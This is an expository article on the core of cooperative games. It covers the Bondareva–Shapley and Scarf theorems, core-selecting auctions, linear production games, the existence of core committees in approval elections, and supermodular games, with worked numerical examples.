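# The core of a cooperative game and its use as a test for group deviations in mechanism design

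## Coalitions, what they can earn, and the core

Cooperative game theory studies what groups can achieve together and how they might divide the proceeds. The core is the set of divisions of a joint gain that no group could improve on by leaving and acting alone. Economists have used the idea to study bargaining and markets since the nineteenth century. More recently, designers of auctions, matching schemes and cost-sharing rules have used it to check their designs, because an outcome outside the core gives some group of participants a reason to overturn it.

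### Players, coalitions and worth

Most game theory starts from individual moves, including who acts when and what each person knows at the time, and its predictions can be sensitive to those details. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, presents the cooperative approach as a way around this problem because it leaves out the moves and starts from what each group can get.

The participants are the *players*. A *coalition* is any group of players, including a single player or all of them. The *characteristic function*, v, gives every coalition S its *worth* v(S), the total its members can earn together without the other players. Three players form seven coalitions and twenty form more than a million, so even listing the worths is laborious in large games.

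One number per coalition is enough only if utility is *transferable*, meaning that players can transfer payoff to one another one for one. In practice, this requires that they all value money in the same way and can pay each other freely. When they cannot, as when patients exchange kidney donors, each coalition needs a set of possible payoff lists instead of a total. The core still makes sense in these games, but the calculations are different.

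The characteristic function usually comes with two more assumptions. The first, which Serrano points out, is that outsiders cannot stop a coalition from getting its worth, so v(S) does not depend on what they do. The second, which Shapley and Shubik (1963) require in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, is that two separate groups earn at least as much after merging as they did apart. This requirement is mild because a merged group can usually keep operating as two.

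### The core as one equation and a list of inequalities

Let N be the set of all players and let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the amounts they receive. The division is *efficient* if these amounts add up to exactly v(N), and *individually rational* if each player gets at least what that player could earn alone.

A coalition *blocks* a division if it can do better for all its members by acting alone. This comes down to a sum. Suppose the members of S together receive less than v(S). Then they can leave, earn v(S), pay each member the old amount and split the surplus equally, so that everyone in S gains. If they already receive v(S) or more, no such plan exists, because they cannot all gain from a total that is no larger. The core is therefore the set of divisions that satisfy

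x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = v(N), and

(the sum of xᵢ over the members of S) ≥ v(S), for every coalition S.

The inequalities for single players are the individual rationality conditions, so every division in the core is individually rational. All the conditions are linear, so the core is a convex set with flat sides, and any average of two divisions in the core is also in the core.

Shapley and Shubik define the same set in terms of domination. One division dominates another if some coalition could secure its share of the first by itself and all its members prefer the first to the second. The core is the set of divisions that no other division dominates.

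### Three players and 120 to divide

A family of three-player games illustrates most of the possible cases. Each player earns 0 alone, every pair earns an amount *a*, and all three together earn 120.

When a = 70, the equal division (40, 40, 40) is in the core because every pair receives 80 and could earn only 70 by leaving. The division (60, 30, 30) is not in the core because players 2 and 3 together receive 60 and could leave, earn 70 and take 35 each. Player 1's payoff would then fall from 60 to 0.

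It is quicker to check each player's share. If a pair must get at least 70 out of 120, the third player can get at most 50. This applies to every pair, so the core for a = 70 is the set of divisions in which nobody gets more than 50. Everyone also gets at least 20, because the other two can get at most 100 between them.

The possible divisions can be drawn as an equilateral triangle in which each corner represents one player taking all 120 and the centre is the equal division. A player's payoff is proportional to the distance from the side opposite that player's corner. The condition on each pair cuts off the third player's corner along a line parallel to the opposite side. With a = 70, the three cuts leave an upside-down triangle around the centre, with corners at (50, 50, 20), (50, 20, 50) and (20, 50, 50). This triangle covers one sixteenth of the original. The rejected division (60, 30,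 30) is in the piece cut off near player 1's corner.

Changing a moves the cuts.

| Worth of each pair, a | Cap on each player, 120 − a | The core inside the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | The whole triangle |
| 40 | 80 | A large hexagon |
| 70 | 50 | A small upside-down triangle |
| 80 | 40 | The single point (40, 40, 40) |
| 120 | 0 | Empty |

Shapley and Shubik worked through every row except a = 70, using a total of 3 instead of 120. They drew from it the rule of thumb, which they call vague, that the more power the middle-sized groups have, the narrower the range of outcomes. Power here depends on how much a pair can offer each member compared with the whole group. At a = 80 both can offer 40 each, and above 80 the core is empty. The core is a hexagon only while a is below 60. The game is supermodular only up to a = 60, meaning that up to that point a player's marginal contribution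 never falls as the coalition grows.

In the bottom row, a = 120, and the players might start from the division (60, 60, 0). Player 3, who gets nothing, offers a deal with 76 for player 1 and 44 for player 3. Player 2 now has nothing and offers player 3 an even split of 60 each. That leaves player 1 with nothing, so player 1 offers 70 to player 2 and keeps 50. Some pair can always gain by making a new deal, so no division ends the process.

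### Where the idea came from

The first version of the core is in Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). People in the book's model can "recontract", or abandon a contract for a better one. For example, an auctioneer drops a provisional bargain with the last bidder when somebody bids higher. Edgeworth calls a contract a settlement if its parties cannot all agree to change it. The settlement is *final* if recontracting with others in the market cannot upset it either.

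Edgeworth showed that when two traders swap two goods, the settlements form a line called the *contract curve*. At any point on it, a change that helps one trader hurts the other. The relevant part of the curve is where both traders do at least as well as they would without a deal, but the theory does not determine which point on that part they will reach. Edgeworth regarded this indeterminacy as an evil and a cause of deadlock.

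Competition narrows the range of final settlements. Suppose a second buyer and a second seller, identical to the first two, join the market, and the sellers are taking nearly all the gains from trade. One seller can now strike a new bargain with both buyers that makes all three better off and leaves the other seller without a partner. That seller has to offer better terms to get back in, so the extreme ends of the curve are no longer final settlements. Each additional buyer-seller pair rules out more of the curve.

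Shapley and Shubik explicitly connected the contract curve to the core. With two traders, the contract curve is the core, because the only coalitions are each trader alone and both together. With more traders, the core is only part of the curve, and it shrinks towards the competitive equilibria as the number of traders grows. These are the allocations that result when everyone trades at prices that balance supply and demand.

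Game theorists arrived at the modern definition of the core in the 1950s, but they disagree on who was first. The American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* reports that the core is commonly credited to Shapley and Donald Gillies. Serrano names Gillies alone. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds the concept in both Shapley's 1952 notes and Gillies's thesis. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, gives priority to a 1955 paper by Shapley.

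### From a mechanism to a cooperative game

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns participants' reports into an allocation and payments. A *report* is whatever the rule asks a participant to state, and it may be false. In an auction, it is usually a list of what the bidder would pay for each item or combination of items. The standard model gives each bidder a *quasi-linear* payoff, which is the value of the items received minus the payment made. Ausubel and Milgrom point out in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that this rules out bidders constrained by their budgets, and they suspect that real bidders often violate the assumption.

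A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. The textbook case is the sealed-bid auction of one item in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the top bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so a bidder who bids their true value wins exactly when the price is worth paying. Group strategy-proofness extends the requirement from one person lying alone to groups coordinating their lies.

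A designer who wants to use the core must first work out what each coalition could earn. Shapley and Shubik's *The Assignment Game I* models a housing market in which each seller owns one house and each buyer wants one. If a seller values a house at 200 and a buyer values it at 250, the two can create a gain of 50 by trading. The price doesn't affect this gain because it only moves money between them. A group of only sellers or only buyers can create no gain. A larger mixed group can earn the total gain from the best pairing of its buyers and sellers.

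An auction with one seller works the same way. The seller is player 0 and the bidders are players 1, 2, 3 and so on. The worth of a coalition that contains the seller is the highest total value its members could get by allocating the goods among themselves. A coalition without the seller has no goods to allocate, so its worth is zero. Hence every coalition that blocks an auction outcome consists of the seller and some of the bidders.

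*Core-Selecting Package Auctions* (Day and Milgrom 2007) includes an example with two identical items. Bidder 1 would pay 10 for the pair but has no use for just one. Bidders 2 and 3 would each pay 10 for one item and nothing extra for a second. The best allocation gives one item each to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of 20. The seller and bidders 2 and 3 can create that 20 without bidder 1, so bidder 1 gets nothing anywhere in the core. The seller and bidder 1 can create 10 by themselves, so the seller must receive at least 10. The core therefore consists of the outcomes in which bidders 2 and 3 win, neither pays more than 10, and their payments total at least 10. The remaining inequalities add no further restriction.

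Suppose the two winning bidders pay 3 each, so the seller collects 6. Bidder 1 could offer 8 for both items, which would be better for the seller and leave bidder 1 with a gain of 2. The seller and bidder 1 therefore block the original outcome.

### Why a designer would check

Day and Milgrom give a practical reason to want a core outcome. If the outcome is in the core, no group that includes the seller can find another deal that all its members prefer, so no group has a motive to renege after the auction. Otherwise, such a deal exists, and someone may seek it through renegotiation or resale. An agreement that bidders make in advance to bypass the auction is also likely to break down if it lies outside the core. When an auctioneer picks an outcome outside the core as computed from the bids, the auctioneer has turned down a group of bidders who offered more in total than the winners are paying.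 Day and Milgrom suggest that this would be hard to explain to the seller, or to the public if the seller is a government.

Participants can also respond by staying away. *Core selection*, a draft paper on auctions in which bidders may both buy and sell, lists participation, efficiency and revenue among the things that can suffer when a design does not guarantee core outcomes.

Ausubel and Milgrom defend the core on different grounds, as a standard for competitive prices. In their argument, several brokers compete to hire the seller and the bidders. A broker pays them wages and keeps the value they create by trading. If a group's wages add up to less than its worth, a broker can hire that group at slightly higher wages and still make a profit, so competition pushes those wages up. Wages stop rising when no broker can profit from hiring any group and no broker makes a loss. These two conditions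 are the core's inequalities and its equation. On this view, a seller who gets less than any core outcome would give is selling below the competitive price.

*Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) notes that many high-stakes auctions around the world have used designs that select core outcomes.

Day and Milgrom concede that the check has full force only if the procedure ends in the core, which depends on how people behave. The auctioneer computes every coalition's worth from reports. In the example, suppose that bidder 1 hopes for a bargain and reports a value of 4 for the pair. Payments of 3 and 3 then pass the test, since the seller gets 6 and the seller and bidder 1 appear able to create only 4. Together they can actually create 10, so after the auction they could still find a deal that both prefer.

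## When a core allocation exists

In the three-player game, the core is empty if a pair can earn more than 80 of the 120 that all three earn together. Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found the general condition behind this cut-off in the 1960s. Mizutani, Lee and Nishino (1994) credit Bondareva with the original proof, which uses linear programming, and Shapley with deriving a less demanding version of the condition. Linear programming, the theory of maximizing or minimizing a sum subject to linear inequalities, suits the problem because the core is defined by a list of linear inequalities.

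### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

Set aside for a moment how much the players actually have, and look for the smallest total payout that would leave no coalition with a reason to go:

minimise x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, subject to

(the sum of xᵢ over the members of S) ≥ v(S), for every coalition S.

The smallest total that gives every coalition S at least v(S) cannot be below v(N), because the group of all players is itself a coalition. If this total equals v(N), the amounts that add up to it form a division in the core. If it is larger, v(N) is too small to satisfy every coalition at once, and the core is empty.

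Every linear program has a companion, its *dual*, with one variable for each inequality in the original. Here that means a weight w(S) of zero or more for every coalition, and the dual is

maximise the sum of w(S) × v(S) over all coalitions, subject to

(the sum of w(S) over the coalitions that contain player i) = 1, for every player i.

Nonnegative weights on coalitions are *balanced* if, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to one. Suppose a payout gives every coalition at least its worth. If we multiply each coalition's inequality by its balanced weight and add the results, the left side is the total payout, because each player's amount appears with weights that sum to one. The total payout is therefore at least the weighted sum of the worths. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest total payout that satisfies every coalition equals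 the largest balanced weighted sum, provided that each problem has at least one admissible solution. Both do, because a large enough payment to everyone satisfies every coalition, and a weight of 1 on the coalition of all players, N, with 0 on every other coalition is balanced.

So the core is non-empty if and only if

(the sum of w(S) × v(S) over all coalitions) ≤ v(N), for every choice of balanced weights.

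This is the Bondareva–Shapley theorem. Game theorists call a game that meets the condition *balanced*.

In *On Market Games*, Shapley and Shubik (1968) interpret the weights as shares of time. Suppose that players can divide their time between coalitions, and that a coalition whose members each give it a third of their time earns a third of its worth. Balanced weights are then a timetable in which every player works exactly full time. The core is empty when some such timetable would earn more than v(N). The simplest timetable splits the players into separate groups, each with a weight of 1. Another, for four players, puts a weight of 1/3 on each of the coalitions {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} and 2/3 on {2, 3, 4}.

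In the three-player game, suppose every pair works half time. The weights are balanced because each player belongs to two pairs. The pairs earn 3 × a/2 in total, which exceeds the 120 available to the whole group exactly when a exceeds 80, and the core is then empty. Shapley and Shubik note that only the minimal balanced collections need checking. Because merging never hurts in this game, collections that contain two coalitions with no member in common can also be skipped, which leaves only the three pairs and the whole group. At a = 100, the pairs would earn 150 by working half time, so the smallest payout that satisfies every coalition is 150, or 50 each, but the players have only 120.

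### Games in which the core is never empty

An auction with one seller always has a core outcome, because giving the seller all of v(N) is in the core. A coalition without the seller is worth zero, so it can't gain by deviating. A coalition with the seller already receives v(N), and no coalition is worth more than that. In the two-item auction of the previous section, this is the outcome in which bidders 2 and 3 pay their full values of 10 each and so gain nothing.

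This argument depends on one person whom every profitable coalition needs, so markets with many owners require a different argument. Shapley and Shubik define a market as a set of traders who each start with some divisible goods and can pay each other money. Each trader's value for goods is *concave*, meaning the average of two bundles is worth at least the average of their values. The worth of a coalition is the highest total value its members can reach by redistributing their own goods. Every such *market game* has a non-empty core.

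The proof starts with the bundles that each coalition's members would hold after their best redistribution. It then gives every trader the average of their bundles across the coalitions they belong to, using the balanced weights. The weights on each trader's coalitions sum to one, so this allocation uses exactly the goods that the traders own. By concavity, each trader values the average bundle at least as highly as the weighted average of the values of the separate bundles. The whole market can therefore reach at least the weighted sum of the coalitions' worths, which is the condition in the theorem.

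Shapley and Shubik give a second proof that uses prices. At the prices that support the best overall allocation, each trader's payoff is the value of their final bundle minus the net cost of acquiring it. If a coalition trades only internally, its total spending at those prices equals its total receipts, so it cannot improve on what its members already have.

Any group of traders in a market is itself a market, so the core stays non-empty whoever leaves. Shapley and Shubik call a game with this property *totally balanced*, and they proved that every totally balanced game arises from some market. A game can have a non-empty core without being totally balanced. Suppose that four players earn 2 together, any three earn 1, each pair among players 1, 2 and 3 earns 1, and all other coalitions earn 0. The allocation that gives each player ½ is in the core. If player 4 leaves, the core is empty,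 because the other three have only 1 to share and each pair can earn 1 by itself. A designer who relies on the core in such a game has to consider whether every player will take part.

The core can also be empty when indivisible goods are worth more together. Suppose three firms each own one radio licence. A single licence is worth nothing, any two are worth 100 to whichever firm holds them, and all three are worth 120. Any two firms can create 100 by giving both their licences to one of them, so this is the three-player game with a = 100. The values are not concave, because the first licence adds nothing and the second adds 100. If a single seller owned all three licences, the core would not be empty.

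Supermodular games are balanced as well.

### Core payoffs from resource prices

In *linear production games*, a single calculation is enough to find a core division. *On the core of linear production games* (Owen, 1975) studies players who pool resources to make goods that sell at fixed prices. Production is linear, so doubling the output takes double the resources.

Suppose a table takes 2 units of wood and 1 of labour and sells for 8, while a chair takes 1 unit of wood and 2 of labour and sells for 7. Ann, Ben and Cat own 12 units of wood and 12 of labour between them. Their best plan is to make 4 tables and 4 chairs, which brings in 60. The dual of this planning problem is to find the resource prices that minimise the total value of the players' stock while keeping the cost of each product's resources at or above its selling price. These prices are 3 for wood and 2 for labour, so the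 resources for a table cost 8 and those for a chair cost 7. Each player receives the value, at these prices, of the resources they brought.

| Player | Wood | Labour | Could earn alone | Core payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | 2 | 16 | 28 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Cat | 0 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

The payoffs add up to 60, and no coalition can object. The conditions on the prices do not depend on who owns what, so the prices 3 and 2 are admissible for every coalition's own planning problem. At those prices, a coalition's resources are therefore worth at least as much as anything it could make and sell. Ben and Cat, for example, hold resources worth 32 and could earn only 28 by themselves. Feltkamp, Koster and colleagues (1993) stress in *Linear Production with Transport of Products, Resources and Technology* that this saves work, because the planner solves one linear program for the whole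 group and never has to compute the worths of the other coalitions. They also extend the method to several production sites with transport between them, and to resources that coalitions control jointly, as long as control over each resource is itself a balanced game.

The core can contain more than the payoffs that come from prices. As more copies of each player are added to the game, the core shrinks towards those payoffs, just as Edgeworth's contract curve shrinks when traders are added. Owen showed that in ordinary cases the core equals those payoffs after a finite number of copies, and gave a counterexample for degenerate cases. *On the Core and Dual Set of Linear Programming Games* later gave the exact condition for finite convergence. In some games no copies are necessary. *Generalized Network Problems Yielding Totally Balanced Games* identifies a class of network flow problems in which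 every core division comes from a set of prices, and the same is true of the housing market in the previous section.

### What to do when the core is empty

When the core is empty, an outside party can keep all the players together by adding money to v(N), on condition that nobody leaves. The smallest sufficient amount is the gap in the Bondareva–Shapley condition, which is the largest balanced weighted sum minus v(N). At a = 100 it is 150 − 120 = 30. Shapley and Shubik define the *cover* of a game by raising each group's worth to the largest balanced weighted sum for that group. They proved that a game has a core exactly when the cover does not raise the worth of the whole group.

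A charge on leaving can also make a stable division possible. If every coalition smaller than the whole group must pay ε to break away, then for a large enough ε there is a division that no coalition can gain by leaving. The *least core* is the set of such divisions at the smallest ε for which any exist. At a = 100, the equal division gives each pair 80, which is 20 less than it could earn by leaving. Any other division gives some pair less than 80, so the smallest ε is 20 and the least core is the single point (40, 40, 40). Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, trace the idea to papers by Shapley and Shubik in 1966 and by Maschler and colleagues in 1979.

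The least core often contains many divisions. The *nucleolus*, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, selects one of them. A coalition's complaint is its worth minus what its members receive. The nucleolus makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. When the core is non-empty, it contains the nucleolus, so the nucleolus can also be used to choose one division from a large core.

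In the two-item auction, bidder 1 gets nothing in every core outcome, and the seller and bidders 2 and 3 together always get exactly 20, so their complaints are always zero. The other complaints can vary. In the nucleolus, bidders 2 and 3 pay 6⅔ each. Each of them keeps 3⅓, and the seller's 13⅓ is also 3⅓ more than the seller and bidder 1 could create together. Lower payments would reduce the seller's margin over a deal with bidder 1, and higher payments would reduce the winners' gains.

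When the core is empty, the least core and the nucleolus reduce the incentive to leave but do not remove it. If pairs can earn 100 and leave without penalty, two players still gain by abandoning the equal division.

### Checking a proposed division

The core has one inequality for each coalition, and 50 players can form about a thousand trillion coalitions. A single blocking coalition is enough to show that a division is outside the core, but showing that it is inside requires ruling out every coalition, and there are too many to check one at a time.

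A game's structure can make it easier to verify that an allocation is in the core. In the workshop example, the prices 3 and 2 prove that the payoffs 28, 20 and 12 give every coalition at least what it could earn on its own, and anyone can check this quickly. A short proof like this is called a *certificate*. Some other core allocations may have no supporting prices, and verifying those requires a different argument.

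### Scarf's theorem: when players cannot transfer payoff

The linear programming proof adds up payoffs across players, which makes sense only if they can pay one another. If they can't, each coalition has a set of achievable payoff lists instead of a single worth, and it blocks an outcome if one of its lists gives every member more than the outcome does.

Herbert Scarf proved the matching existence theorem in 1967. Suppose every coalition in a collection with balanced weights can give its own members their payoffs from a list covering all the players. The game is balanced if, whenever this happens, all the players together can achieve the whole list. Every balanced game of this kind has a non-empty core, under mild technical conditions such as players always being able to accept less than they could have had.

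Since there is no single total to minimise, Scarf could not use linear programming duality. Mizutani and colleagues describe his method as a procedure that finds a core outcome. Shapley's *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments* (1972) gives another proof, which also searches along a path. It generalises Sperner's lemma, which is about labelling the corners of small cells in a subdivided triangle. In Shapley's version, the labels are coalitions, and there is always a cell whose labels form a balanced collection.

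Scarf's theorem guarantees a nonempty core for every balanced game without transferable utility, but the converse is false. Shapley and Shubik point out that some of these games have a nonempty core even though they are not balanced. A puzzle about elections turned out to involve games of this kind.

### Committees and the claim to seats

In an *approval* election for a committee of k candidates, each of n voters marks the candidates they approve. A voter's payoff is the number of committee members they approve. Voters cannot transfer this payoff to one another, so *Multi-Winner Voting Games in TU and NTU* (Chen and Hatschka, 2026) analyzes the problem using the core with non-transferable utility.

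With n voters and k seats, a group can claim one seat for every n/k of its members. The group blocks a committee if some set of candidates, no larger than the number of seats it can claim, gives every member more approved candidates than the committee does. Berker and colleagues give an example with six voters, five candidates and three seats, so two voters can claim one seat.

| Voters | Approved candidates |
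|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 and 3 | B, D |
| 4 and 5 | B, E |
| 6 | D, E |

The committee {A, C, E} is not in the core. Voters 2 to 5 can claim two seats, and they all prefer {B, E}, which takes voters 2 and 3 from no approved member to one and voters 4 and 5 from one to two. No group can block {B, D, E}.

Voters 2 to 5 cannot leave, however. The seller and a losing bidder in an auction own the goods and money they need for a separate deal, but four voters cannot walk off with two seats on a council that decides for everyone. Their claim to those seats comes from the definition of the core, which *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) explains by imagining that each voter has one dollar and a seat costs n/k dollars. Voters can object that a committee outside the core represents them unfairly, but this does not mean the committee will fall apart. Leaving is possible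 in a case that Berker and colleagues mention, where participants who pool data to train a shared model could withdraw and train their own.

Whether a core committee exists also depends on the requirement that every member of a blocking group must gain. Suppose four voters each approve only their own favourite, and there are two seats. The two voters without a representative can claim one seat, but only one of them would gain from it, so they do not block. If a group could block whenever one member gained and no other member lost, such a pair would block every committee. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) note in *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* that this stricter version of the core is empty here.

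### A question open from 2017 to 2026

Aziz, Brill and colleagues introduced this core in 2017 but did not determine whether it can ever be empty. The question is difficult because each candidate must be either elected or not. If candidates could hold fractions of seats, the core would never be empty, which follows from an older argument about personal prices for public goods.

An example from Becker and colleagues shows why Scarf's theorem does not settle whether the core is non-empty. Six voters form two triangles, and each side of a triangle is a candidate approved by the two voters at its ends. There are three seats, so any two voters can claim one, and a pair that shares a candidate can use it to elect someone both approve. The six such pairs, each with weight ½, form a balanced collection, so Scarf's condition would require a committee that gives every voter an approved member. No such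 committee exists, because at least two of the three winners must come from the same triangle, where they share a voter, which leaves at least one other voter without an approved member. The game is therefore not balanced, but its core is non-empty. A committee with two winners from one triangle and one from the other leaves only one voter without an approved member. That voter cannot claim a seat alone, and anyone who joined them in claiming a single seat would need two approved candidates in it to be better off.

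The natural strategy was to find a voting rule that always selects a committee in the core. The favourite was Proportional Approval Voting, which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. Each voter adds 1 to a committee's score for the first member they approve of, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and the committee with the highest total wins.

Peters (2025), in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*, used linear programming to test when this rule gives a core committee. He fixed a committee and a rival set of candidates and treated the share of voters who cast each possible ballot as unknown. The conditions that no single swap raises the committee's score and that the rival set has enough supporters are then linear inequalities, so a linear program can decide whether any electorate, of any size, satisfies them all. With up to seven seats, none does, so the rule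 always gives a core committee. With eight seats, at least one of its winning committees is in the core, but others that tie with it may not be. Peters also used a modified rule to prove that a core committee exists in any election with up to 15 candidates, but that rule can fail with 16. In 2026, Becker and colleagues proved existence for elections with up to seven different ballots, and Goel and colleagues proved it for up to eight voters.

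Thiele's rule does fail in larger elections. Becker and colleagues give a case with three voters and 18 seats. Voters 1 and 2 both approve the same ten candidates, and each also approves one personal favourite. Voter 3 approves eight others. The rule elects the ten shared candidates and all eight of voter 3's, because replacing one of voter 3's candidates with a personal favourite would add 1/11 to the score and subtract 1/8. Yet voters 1 and 2 are two thirds of the electorate and can claim 12 seats, enough for the shared ten and both favourites. Each would then have 11 approved members instead of 10.

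The rule treats voters 1 and 2 as well served because each has ten approved members, and it ignores that the same ten seats serve both of them. Peters reports that he and Piotr Skowron had earlier proved that any rule based only on how many approved winners each voter gets sometimes selects an outcome outside the core.

### Four conditions on payments

In September 2026, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that the core is never empty. Their proof keeps track of who pays for which seat. Each voter has one unit of money, a seat costs n/k, and the payments must meet four conditions:

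- Voters divide their unit between the winners they approve and a reserve that they keep.
- A voter's reserve is at least as large as their payment to any single winner.
- For every losing candidate, the reserves of the voters who approve that candidate add up to less than n/k.
- No winner receives more than n/k in total.

If such payments exist, no group can block the committee. Suppose a group S tried to block it with a set of candidates T. For each candidate they approve in T, let each member pay their old payment if the candidate is already on the committee and their whole reserve if the candidate is new. Every member approves more candidates in T than on the committee. So each approved winner missing from T can be matched with a different new approved candidate, leaving at least one new approved candidate unmatched. The member's reserve is at least as large as their old payment for each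 missing winner, and they pay the reserve again for the unmatched candidate. Each member therefore pays at least 1, and the group pays at least |S|.

Each winning candidate in T receives at most n/k, and each losing candidate receives strictly less. T contains at least one losing candidate, so the total is less than n/k times the size of T. The group therefore has fewer than n/k members per candidate in T, too few to claim that many seats.

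In the 18-seat election, where a seat costs 3/18 = 1/6, all four conditions hold for the committee with the ten shared candidates, both personal favourites and six of voter 3's candidates. Voters 1 and 2 can each split their unit into twelve equal parts, with ten for the shared candidates, one for the personal favourite and one as a reserve. Each shared candidate then collects exactly 1/6. Voter 3 splits a unit into seven equal parts, six for winners and one as a reserve. The only losing candidates are voter 3's other two, and their support is 1/7, which is less than 1/6. The conditions cannot hold for the committee that Thiele's rule elects. Voters 1 and 2 can together spend at most 10/6 on that committee, so at least one of them keeps a reserve of 1/6 or more, and that voter's favourite has enough support to win a seat.

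The payments are a certificate that a committee is in the core, like the resource prices in the workshop. Without them, checking whether a given committee is in the core is coNP-complete, so no fast method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. The four conditions on the payments are linear, so a computer can quickly decide whether suitable payments exist. These conditions are slightly stricter than the core, and Becker and colleagues call the stronger property *core+*. A core committee may therefore lack such payments, but the theorem guarantees that every election has a committee with them.

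### Why suitable payments always exist

Becker and colleagues score a committee by its *harmonic entropy*, which is what they call a measure of how evenly its voters can spread their money while meeting every condition except the one on losing candidates. For a voter who splits a unit equally, it equals the score in Thiele's rule, and uneven splits score lower.

Suppose the supporters of some losing candidate hold reserves totaling n/k or more. If the candidate joins the committee, each supporter can pay by reducing their largest amounts to a common level. The measure is defined so that each supporter's score then rises by exactly their old reserve. If the candidate would collect more than n/k, a weighted average of the old and new payments reduces the candidate's total to n/k and still raises the overall score by at least n/k.

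The committee now has one member too many. The voters have n units of money for k + 1 winners, so even if they spend their reserves on the committee, some winner receives at most n/(k + 1). Removing that winner lowers the score by at most this amount. The gain was larger than this loss, so the swap raises the score. A committee that no swap can improve must therefore meet all four conditions.

The same argument gives an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the election. The algorithm starts with any committee and repeatedly makes swaps that raise the score by at least a fixed amount. It eventually stops because the score cannot exceed a fixed maximum. In an election with eight seats, it makes at most 391 swaps, regardless of the number of voters. It uses linear programs to evaluate each swap. Finding the committee with the highest score is NP-hard, but the proof does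 not require finding that committee.

The ABCVotingLean project has verified the existence theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Becker and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the voting rule and the proof in a long interactive session. They first looked for an approximate result, then suggested aiming for core+ after the model reached the entropy approach.

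The theorem also holds when groups need fewer voters per seat. The same proof works if the requirement is just above n/(k + 1), and Becker and colleagues extend the result to groups with strictly more than n/(k + 1) voters per seat.

Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, adapted the method to public budgets, where projects have different costs and voters may value them by different amounts. The core can be empty in that setting, so Skowron proved a weaker guarantee that in every group with a claim, at least one member would gain less than one unit, where one unit is the most that any project can be worth to a voter. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (2026) notes that for approval committees this guarantee is equivalent to the core, because a voter who gains at all gains at least one whole candidate. This reasoning does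 not depend on equal costs, so Skowron's theorem also gives an outcome in the core when voters count the approved projects that receive funding. Peters had listed that case as open in 2025.

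## Supermodular games and their cores

The Bondareva–Shapley condition determines whether the core is nonempty, but applying it directly means comparing a huge number of balanced weights. Supermodular games don't require this check because their core is never empty, and a simple procedure finds every corner of it. Lloyd Shapley first described these games in a RAND memorandum, *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (1965), and published the results in 1971. He called the games *convex*, and many authors still do. The name does not refer to the shape of the core, which is convex in every game.

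### Two forms of one condition

This example of a supermodular game is adapted from an application in Dutta and Ray's *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints* (1989). Workers 1, 2 and 3 can produce goods worth 80, 40 and 20. Any group must first pay a set-up cost of 60, and a group that can't cover it doesn't start. Worker 1 alone therefore earns 20, and workers 2 and 3 earn nothing alone or as a pair. Workers 1 and 2 earn 60, workers 1 and 3 earn 40, and all three earn 80. Worker 1 adds 20 to an empty firm, 40 to worker 3, 60 to worker 2 and 80 to both, so the marginal contribution never falls as the group grows.

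A game is *supermodular* if this holds for every player:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T),

whenever S is part of T and player i is in neither. Here S ∪ {i} is the group S with player i added, and S may be empty, in which case v(S) is 0.

The second form compares two overlapping groups. Let S ∪ T be the players in at least one of them and S ∩ T the players in both. Then

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T), for all S and T.

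If S and T have no member in common, this is the familiar requirement that merging never hurts.

Applying the second form to the groups S ∪ {i} and T, whose union is T ∪ {i} and whose intersection is S, gives the first form after rearranging. For the other direction, suppose the members of S outside T join S ∩ T one at a time, forming S, and join T in the same order, forming S ∪ T. At every step, the group that started from T contains the group that started from S ∩ T, so by the first form the new player adds at least as much to it. The total rise from T to S ∪ T is therefore at least the rise from S ∩ T to S, which is the second form.

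A third equivalent condition, listed in *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023), is quicker to check. For any group S and any two players i and j outside it, i must add at least as much after j joins S as before. In the three-player family, where a pair earns a and all three earn 120, this requires 0 ≤ a when S is empty and a ≤ 120 − a when S contains the third player. The game is therefore supermodular when a is between 0 and 60.

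### Paying the players as they arrive

The *marginal vector* for an ordering of the players gives each player their marginal contribution when the players join one at a time in that order. Shapley proved that in a supermodular game every marginal vector is in the core.

Each player's payment is the worth of the group after they arrive minus its worth before, so the payments add up to v(N). If only the members of a coalition S arrived, in the same order, their marginal contributions would add up to v(S). When everyone arrives, each member of S joins a group that contains the same earlier members of S and possibly some outsiders, so by supermodularity they contribute at least as much. The members of S therefore receive at least v(S) in total, and no coalition can block.

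For the three workers, the six orders give the following payoffs.

| Order of arrival | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 | 10 |

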